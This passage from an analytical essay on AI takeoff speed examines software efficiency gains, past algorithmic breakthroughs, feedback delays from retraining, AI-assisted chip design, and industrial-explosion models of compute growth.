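Better figures for efficiency growth would narrow the range most. In Tadepalli's simulation, knowing efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 percent. Both conditions held in 85 percent of the draws from the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none from the slowest fifth. Cunningham and colleagues also list efficiency growth inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns, along with how companies divide their research spending and how much their models contribute.

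AI companies could supply much of this without revealing their methods. They know how much compute they used for recent models, which outsiders have mostly had to guess since 2024. They could also train models to the same performance with each year's methods and publish how much the required compute fell. Repeating this at several scales would be most informative. If recent methods save as much compute in small runs as in large ones, software can keep improving without larger runs. But if the savings appear only in the largest runs, past growth is a much weaker guide to what researchers could do with a fixed supply of chips.

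The companies would also need to report how fast their research inputs are growing, including the chips that run AI researchers. If effort grows 2.4-fold a year, r is 0.8 if efficiency doubles each year and 2.7 if it grows tenfold. If effort has recently been growing tenfold a year because of AI labour, r is only 1 even if efficiency also grows tenfold.

Capability is also getting harder to measure, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this includes the skills that matter for AI research. It is therefore better to start by measuring efficiency at a fixed, older level of performance. This would not show how much of the efficiency gain depended on experiments, which would require tests with a restricted supply of chips.

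## Whether software gains arrive in sudden steps

Software could improve suddenly in two ways on a fixed stock of chips. A developer could make one discovery worth years of ordinary progress, or AI systems doing research could find many small improvements so quickly that they add up to years of ordinary progress in a few months. Past discoveries give some idea of how large a single step can be. The pace of the small improvements depends on how long each one takes to reach the AI systems looking for the next.

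### The largest discoveries so far

Gundlach and colleagues used experiments to estimate the efficiency gains from two well-known discoveries, the transformer and compute-optimal training, which divides compute better between model size and data. The last column converts each gain into years of progress, assuming that algorithmic efficiency normally triples every year.

| Discovery | Gain in equivalent compute | Years of ordinary progress |
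|---|---|---|
| Transformer, easy target in small models | 7.9× | 1.9 |
| Transformer, harder target in small models | 29× | 3.1 |
| Transformer, at 2017 compute levels | 77× | 4.0 |
| Transformer, at 2023 compute levels | 352× | 5.3 |
| Compute-optimal training, at 2023 compute levels | 3.7× | 1.2 |

The last three figures are extrapolations from small models. The threefold average also includes both discoveries, so gains in the years without them must have been below that average.

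The gain from the transformer paper, equal to four years of progress, was less sudden than it looks because it took time to spread. Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017 as a translation system, OpenAI built the first GPT on it a year later, and Google's BERT followed that October. Part of the advantage also came only with scale, since on these estimates it grew more than fourfold between the compute levels of 2017 and 2023. Developers now have far more chips and could adopt a successor faster. If one of them got a discovery of the same size into a frontier model within six months, it would make four years of software progress in that time.

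Compute-optimal training was a smaller step and easier to copy. DeepMind showed in March 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model outperformed its earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher model with the same training compute. Rivals only had to train a smaller model on more text, as Meta did with Llama within a year.

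Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024, work through a problem at length before they answer. Their gain is hard to express as a single amount of training compute because it was large in mathematics and programming but much smaller in writing or recalling facts, and because part of it comes from using more compute on each answer. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar scores, four months later. Such copying spreads a jump in capability across the industry but does not make the jump smaller.

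Capability measures show a steeper trend in this period rather than a single step. Epoch AI's index has risen nearly twice as fast since about April 2024 as it did before. That estimated date is five months before o1-preview, so reasoning models may not be the whole explanation. METR's longest time horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about 12 hours in the year to February 2026, which would have taken 27 months at the old pace. Several successive models contributed to that rise. The comparison is rough because METR revised its estimates in between.

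There has been one discovery as important as the transformer in the 14 years since AlexNet, which is weak evidence of how often such discoveries occur. If the true rate were one every 14 years and AI made software research eight times as fast, another would come about every two years.

Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion extrapolates smooth trends and leaves out sudden discoveries. Davidson and Houlden warn that it therefore understates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions. AI might find a radically new approach, or the current one might stop yielding gains soon after AI takes over the research. They think 30 years of progress in one year would probably require a new approach, because achieving it with existing methods would require an efficiency gain of 30 orders of magnitude.

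### A test case from mathematics

Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers, so a much faster way to multiply them seems like it could cause a jump. AI found such a method in autumn 2026.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the ordinary way takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to smaller blocks reduces the count to about n^2.81. By 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. As Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI's AI-generated proofs lowered it to 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. In November OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and also formalized it for the proof checker Lean.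 *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) re-proves the October result with a different mathematical tool and extends it to every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations.

A matrix multiplication method with an exponent of 2.25 takes C × n^2.25 operations to multiply two n × n matrices, where C is a constant that the exponent leaves out. It uses fewer operations than the n³ method only if n exceeds C^(4/3). If C were 1, the method would cut the count for n = 10,000 from a trillion to a billion, a thousandfold saving equal to more than six years of progress at the usual threefold yearly rate. If C were a billion, n would have to exceed a trillion, and a single matrix would have 10²⁴ entries, while a model with 5 trillion parameters has 5 × 10¹² numbers in all its matrices together.

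Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, worked out an explicit version of the algorithm, which OpenAI's October proof had not supplied. Pass calls it "galactic" because the constants are enormous. The construction gets c + 2 products of polynomials out of c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer inputs. For a given c, the exponent can come as close as one likes to:

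(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

This is 2.367 for c = 10, barely below the old record, and 2.261 for c = 100. It approaches 2.25 only as c grows without limit. Getting close to any of these values also requires repeating the construction over many variables and many rounds, so the basic recipe becomes huge before the saving appears.

No published result shows the new method or the older line of research speeding up training at the sizes developers use, and Maier writes that the new method would not change practical computing. *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the older line's best exponent by less than 0.00002, and notes that an exponent alone doesn't show at what size a method becomes worthwhile. Even Strassen's method, which has a far smaller constant factor, saves only an eighth of the multiplications each time a program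 applies it. Extra additions and data movement cancel much of that saving on chips designed for the ordinary method.

The November proof doesn't rule out a practical method either. OpenAI's paper puts the minimum for any exact method at n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, that is about 2,000 times fewer than the ordinary method uses, but nobody knows how to get near that limit at such sizes. So AI made more progress on the exponent in a few weeks than people had in decades, but this hasn't reduced the cost of training.

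### The delay before an improvement pays off

Small improvements can compound only as fast as they get back into the research. Somebody, human or AI, has to find an improvement, test it, train a model with it, check the model and put it to work. Mikhail Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes this delay. Its central quantity is a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use for the new infections that each case causes:

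R = χa / σ

This R is unrelated to the research labour in earlier formulas. The gain a measures how much a small rise in AI capability would increase the productivity of later research, before any losses. The fraction χ, between 0 and 1, is the part of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises. If a is 6, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, then R is 1.5, and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, whereas they would shrink if R were below 1.

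Burtsev follows a small extra gain, ξ, on top of the progress that would have happened anyway:

dξ/dt = vσ × [R × ξ(t − τ) − ξ(t)]

Here v is the overall pace of progress and τ is the delay between an improvement and its effect on research. The last term shrinks the extra gain, because a developer that gets ahead finds its next steps harder. The other term adds the benefit of the gain, based on its size τ earlier.

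If research is extremely fast, the delay is all that holds the gain back. It then grows R-fold in each period τ, which is a continuous growth rate of ln R / τ. With R = 2 and τ of six months, that rate is 1.39 per year, and the gain doubles every six months. More chips or researchers can't make it double any faster unless they also raise R or shorten τ. The table gives the shortest possible doubling time for other values:

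| R | Delay of 12 months | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 years | 3.6 years | 7 months |
| 1.5 | 21 months | 10 months | 7 weeks |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 months | 1 month |
| 4 | 6 months | 3 months | 2 weeks |

At slower research speeds, the gain grows more slowly than this. With R = 2 and a six-month delay again, and with vσ, the rate at which the gain would fade without feedback, set to 1 per year, the equation gives a doubling time of about 16 months. If research goes ten times as fast, it falls to about seven months, close to the limit of six.

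The limit applies only to a small extra gain, and total capability can rise much faster. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, which keeps the six-month delay, AI goes from broadly human-level ability to far beyond it in 0.45 years, compared with 72 years without any feedback. This can take less than one delay because improvements from the previous half-year are already taking effect. Burtsev chose the delay and the strength of the feedback as illustrations, not from measurements, so these times aren't forecasts.

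The model also connects the two routes to a jump. As a research approach nears its limit, σ rises according to σ = β/(X − x), where x is current capability, X is the most the approach can reach and β is a constant. R eventually drops below 1 and the amplification ends. A breakthrough that raises X can restart it. If capability is at 80 percent of the limit and a discovery raises the limit by a fifth, the remaining room doubles, so σ halves and R doubles at once. A large discovery could therefore set off a new round of quick small improvements, and takeoff could come in several bursts separated by slower periods.

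Copying between rivals also strengthens the feedback. If two developers each have an R of 0.8 from their own improvements and gain another 0.3 from each other's, the pair has an R of 1.1, although neither would get above 1 alone. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, developers that share freely cross the gap in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories take 6.1 years despite putting in more research effort.

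### Retraining from scratch

Training a new model is the most obvious source of delay. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that a frontier training run takes about three months and that new frontier models arrive one to two years apart. It covers the case where AI does all the research and software improves much faster than this pace.

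If the analysis ignores retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, on Forethought's median assumptions. With retraining, the pace can double only if training runs also take half as long. A developer can halve training time by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings of software instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. Retraining matters more if acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

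Forethought also built a simple numerical model in which retraining causes a much longer delay. It assumes that AI that can do all the research has just finished a 100-day training run, and that software efficiency doubles about every month, roughly ten times as fast as today. The developer uses half its compute to look for better algorithms and half to keep training the AI. After 60 days, each training operation is worth four of the original ones, but the AI's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold because the first 100 days used the old methods.

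The table shows how long software takes to reach infinity in this model, so the comparison between columns means more than the times themselves.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

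Retraining roughly triples the time an explosion takes if the first run took 100 days and doubles it if the run took 30. The 20 percent estimate is much lower because it assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, while the numerical model assumes that full automation arrives when runs still take months. Retraining would therefore slow an explosion most if automation came as a surprise. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs already take a month or less, or developers get large gains without retraining.

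In Forethought's later simulation, including retraining barely changes the odds of rapid progress. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year rises from 56 to 57 percent, and the chance of more than ten years rises from 17 to 19 percent. The odds don't fall, partly because developers can return to longer training runs when progress slows, which softens the slowdown. But the simulation already allows for training time in its estimate of the initial speed-up, so this comparison tests only how retraining affects later acceleration.

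Many software improvements don't need a new model. Forethought lists better prompts, better use of tools, programs that let a model work as an agent, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits so that it runs on less compute. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on an existing model, may also belong on the list. Developers can also store results they would otherwise compute again, or send easy tasks to smaller models. Within days, a developer could be using some of these improvements to run more AI researchers on the same chips.

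But these gains may run out sooner. Forethought suspects that returns diminish steeply when developers keep improving the software around the same underlying model. For example, a developer that has quantized a model from 16 bits to 4 can't halve the number of bits many more times.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of model development than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until a part that AI can't improve holds everything back.

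Their simplest example has two necessary processes whose compute costs add up. If A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve and A₂ the efficiency of the one it can, overall efficiency A is:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the second process initially uses 90 percent of the compute and AI repeatedly makes it ten times as efficient. The last column again assumes that efficiency normally triples every year.

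| Total improvement in the second process | Overall gain | Ordinary progress added by the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 5.3× | 18 months |
| 100× | 9.2× | 6 months |
| 1,000× | 9.9× | less than 1 month |

If each tenfold improvement took AI three months, the first three months would bring a year and a half of progress. Six months later the acceleration would be over, even though AI would still be improving one process as fast as ever, because overall efficiency could not rise more than tenfold without progress on the other. A practical breakthrough in matrix multiplication would be limited in the same way, because training also involves moving data between chips, which takes time.

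A spurt can also end because a component nears its limit. If the low-level programs that run a model's calculations already reach 50 percent of the chips' maximum speed, even perfect programs could only double that.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where checking a result takes little compute, as in making models run faster or getting more out of an existing model. Testing a new network design takes much more, because researchers have to train models, perhaps large ones, that use it. Results about the exponent of matrix multiplication also take little compute to check, since a computer can verify a formal proof without training anything.

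If they are right, the improvements that AI finds fastest will often be ones that developers can also use fastest, but many of these can yield only limited gains. The largest gain on record came from a new network design, which takes a lot of compute to test and requires developers to train a new model to benefit. A burst of faster improvement could still bring a year or two of progress in a few months. To sustain that pace, AI would also have to speed up the parts of research that depend on compute-intensive tests.

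## Whether AI could speed up the building of chips and power plants

AI could speed up the growth of chip and power supply, which is taken as given in the smoothing argument. It could design better chips for existing factories, help build more factories and power plants, and earn the money that pays for both. How much this matters for takeoff depends mostly on how long manufacturing and construction take.

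Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves AI software. In the chip technology loop, it improves the design of chips and the methods for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. They call an explosion driven by the first two loops an AI-technology explosion, and one driven by all three a full-stack explosion.

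Forethought has estimated the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own. The delays below are rough figures based on current lead times.

| Loop | Delay before it adds much effective compute | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | days to months | about 50% |
| Chip technology | 1–3 years | about 65% |
| Chip production | 1–5 years | about 80% |

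The slowest feedback loop, in which factories, robots and AI build more of themselves, is the most likely to make growth accelerate, because a second factory is no harder to build than the first, while new ideas get harder to find. If factories, robots and AI can together produce everything needed to copy themselves, doubling all of them doubles output. Any efficiency gain on top of that makes growth accelerate, at least until natural resources run short.

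### Better chips from existing factories

OpenAI says its own models helped it take its first in-house chip, Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished layout to the factory, in nine months. The models helped explore possible implementations and shorten the rounds of design, measurement and checking. Tom's Hardware gives the usual time as 1.5 to 2 years but adds that OpenAI's partner Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from chip to chip, so AI's share of the saving is unclear.

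The chip analysts Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months for OpenAI's chip, starting when the first team was hired in mid-2024. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman also described a modest role for AI. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), he said that engineers gave the AI components they had already optimised, and it searched for better combinations of settings. This made the design considerably smaller and saved weeks.

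Design is only part of the time it takes to bring a chip into use. Sixteen months from mid-2024 puts the tape-out in autumn 2025. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI had begun testing the chip and planned to use it for customers' queries later that year. Manufacturing, testing and preparation therefore took about another year, and using AI to finish the design sooner would not have shortened them.

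AI can already design a simple chip in less than a day. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours. The paper compares the processor's performance to that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. The layout measures 70 by 70 micrometres. Jalapeño has more than 100,000 times that area, which is about the most a chip-printing machine can expose at once.

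The follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), reports an AI accelerator designed in 80 hours. It also reports that the earlier agent reasoned poorly about a chip's overall structure and needed very precise instructions. Published designs for similar processors may also have been in its models' training data. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents did the detailed design and checking of a processor, but a human set the goals, suggested the main directions and decided when to stop.

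Even an excellent chip design would take time to change the compute stock. Suppose AI found a design that doubled the computation from the same wafers, memory and power, and every factory switched to it at once. At the recent growth rate, a year's new chips add 1.5 times the existing stock, so the stock grows 2.5-fold. With the better design, they would add three times the existing stock, and it would grow fourfold. After a year, the industry would have 1.6 times as much compute as otherwise, putting it about six months ahead of the recent trend.

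### Money for more factories and power

AI can speed up construction without automating any of it, because AI companies can pay suppliers to expand. Patel and Dean (2025) argue in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that there is a lot of room for this. TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, while Nvidia earned about $100 billion in a single year using roughly a fifth of TSMC's capacity. One year of Nvidia's profits could have covered TSMC's previous three years of investment. TSMC's budget for 2026 is about twice its yearly average over those five years, so some of the money is already going into factories.

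They make a similar calculation for electricity. The three largest makers of gas turbines expected to sell about 100 gigawatts of capacity over five years for $100 billion, and together they invested about $5 billion a year. If data-centre owners paid double, the extra $100 billion would equal 20 years of that investment. Power generation is only about 7 percent of a data centre's cost, so the owners could afford to pay double if it got their chips running sooner.

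Turbine makers have reason to be cautious about expanding. In the early 2000s they expanded for a surge in electricity demand that then collapsed, and the excess capacity almost bankrupted them. At normal profit margins, a new turbine factory pays off only if demand lasts 10 to 30 years. An AI company can persuade them to expand by paying enough in advance, but it still has to wait for the factory to be built.

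Skilled labour may be harder to get. More than 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 417,000 people. The United States has 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. Higher pay can draw workers from other projects, but training new electricians takes years.

Better planning can avoid some construction. New power sources can wait more than five years for a grid connection, but a Duke University study that Patel and Dean cite found 76 gigawatts of spare transmission capacity in the United States. Data centres could use it if they agreed to cut their demand for about 22 hours a year. Companies can also put gas turbines next to the data centre, or build computing halls in factories and ship them as finished modules. These methods could bring capacity online within a year or two, while a new leading-edge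 fab takes four or five.

For this reason, extra revenue would at first mostly raise prices or take chips and power from other buyers. Cunningham and colleagues include the revenue loop in their model of AI progress, but warn that limits on power and capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could restrain it.

### The industrial explosion

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use the term "industrial explosion" for what might happen once AI and robots can replace almost all skilled human labour. Today, a country that keeps adding machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. An automated industry could build its own workers, along with the mines, power plants and factories they need, and keep doubling in size.

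MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that new power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, ignoring permits. Tesla's Shanghai factory took ten months. In their example, a group of automated factories could copy itself in two years at full effort, and spends three-quarters of its effort on doing so. The number of factories then grows 1.75-fold every two years, which means it doubles about every two and a half years. They think doubling times could eventually fall to months, or even to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week. The fruit fly comparison shows that fast self-copying is physically possible, but it is weak evidence of how soon a chip factory could do it.

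*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment it holds. Binder added the cost of robots and chips to replace human workers, then calculated the fastest the whole system could grow using 2017 production methods. It could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Reinvesting only half of its output would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months.

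The start would be slower because the economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then another two to double again.

These rates are modest compared with the recent growth in AI compute. If physical output doubled every 18 months and chip production kept pace, the number of chips made would grow about 1.6-fold a year. If computing power per dollar also kept rising at its recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, compute would grow 2.4-fold a year, almost exactly the present rate. The industrial explosion Binder calculates would therefore let compute keep growing at its recent pace long after AI companies had run out of wafers and money to take from other uses, but it would not greatly raise that pace. Binder thinks the true maximum is higher, because AI would change production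 methods designed around human workers.

Permits could slow the construction of fabs and power plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a country that waived them could soon have most of the world's industry, so other countries would be under pressure to do the same. That may be right over a decade, but an AI company that needs chips next year can't easily move a fab's supply chain to a more permissive country.

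Some work may also remain that only people can do. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This works for tasks that people can learn quickly, but less well for the work of the few specialists who build and adjust chip-making machines, and those machines were already in short supply in 2026. Before capable robots exist, AI could help by guiding less experienced workers step by step, but there is much less public evidence of AI shortening construction than of AI shortening chip design.

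### How weak loops can reinforce each other

Even if the software loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, it could accelerate with help from hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth accelerates if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

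A simplified version with two fields, software and chips, shows how to test this. Each number in the table below is how much further progress, in percent, a 1 percent advance allows without progress slowing down. For a field on its own, this number is r, the returns to research.

| | From a 1% advance in software | From a 1% advance in chips |
|---|---|---|
| Further progress in software | 0.7% | 0.4% |
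| Further progress in chips | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Each field would slow down on its own, because 1 percent of progress supports only another 0.7 percent. But if software and chips both advance by 1 percent, each can advance by a further 1.1 percent, 0.7 from its own progress and 0.4 from the other's, so progress in both accelerates.

In mathematical terms, the four numbers form a feedback matrix, and 1.1 is its dominant eigenvalue, the factor by which it multiplies an advance that is in the right proportion across the two fields. The eigenvalues x are the solutions of:

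(0.7 − x)² − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0

The two values are 1.1 and 0.3. Progress can keep accelerating if the larger one is above 1. The same test works for any number of fields. The revenue loop raises the numbers, since progress in any field that increases output also pays for research in other fields.

When both own-loops are 0.7, the dominant eigenvalue is 0.7 plus the square root of the product of the two cross-effects. If better software helped chips by only 0.2 instead of 0.4, the eigenvalue would be 0.7 + √0.08, or 0.98, and progress would gradually slow. If software didn't help chips at all, the eigenvalue would be 0.7, however much chips helped software. The result therefore depends on AI helping chip development substantially, and the evidence so far shows modest savings there.

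Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent of work automated in other sectors, growth in the model became infinite within six years. They found that bottlenecks didn't prevent this as long as AI took over tasks fast enough. As in the software models, infinite growth isn't a literal forecast.

The eigenvalue shows whether progress can accelerate, but not how soon. Suppose, as in the earlier table of doubling times, that software efficiency first doubles in three months, and that the first chips designed with the software's help take a year to arrive. Until those chips can speed it up, software improves only through its own loop of 0.7. It becomes about eight times as efficient in that year, but progress slows considerably, and the next doubling would take more than seven months without the new chips.

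### Which loop would finish first

The same assumptions give a rough order of events for other values of r. If r is 2, a thousandfold gain in software takes ten months. By then, a chip whose design began on the first day would still be in testing, and work on a new fab would barely have started. If r is 1, the gain takes two and a half years, and AI-designed chips would arrive partway through. If r is 0.7, it takes 13 years, long enough for companies to build several rounds of fabs and power plants. Hardware would therefore matter more in slower software explosions.

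Chip production would also start expanding before takeoff. AI revenue is already paying for factories that should open in 2027 and 2028, and AI does some chip design. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the new chips in the first year of takeoff will come mostly from factories that exist or are under construction now. Their output could grow quickly, but few decisions made after takeoff begins could change it much within that year.

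The smoothing view's assumption about supply is therefore reasonable for the first year or so of takeoff. It is less reasonable over three years, because better chip designs could reach data centres by then, and poor over ten. A software explosion that had reached its limits could resume as new hardware arrived, with far more capable AI directing the construction. In a slower takeoff, the feedback loops would overlap from the start, and chip supply might keep growing at its recent pace well after it would otherwise have slowed.
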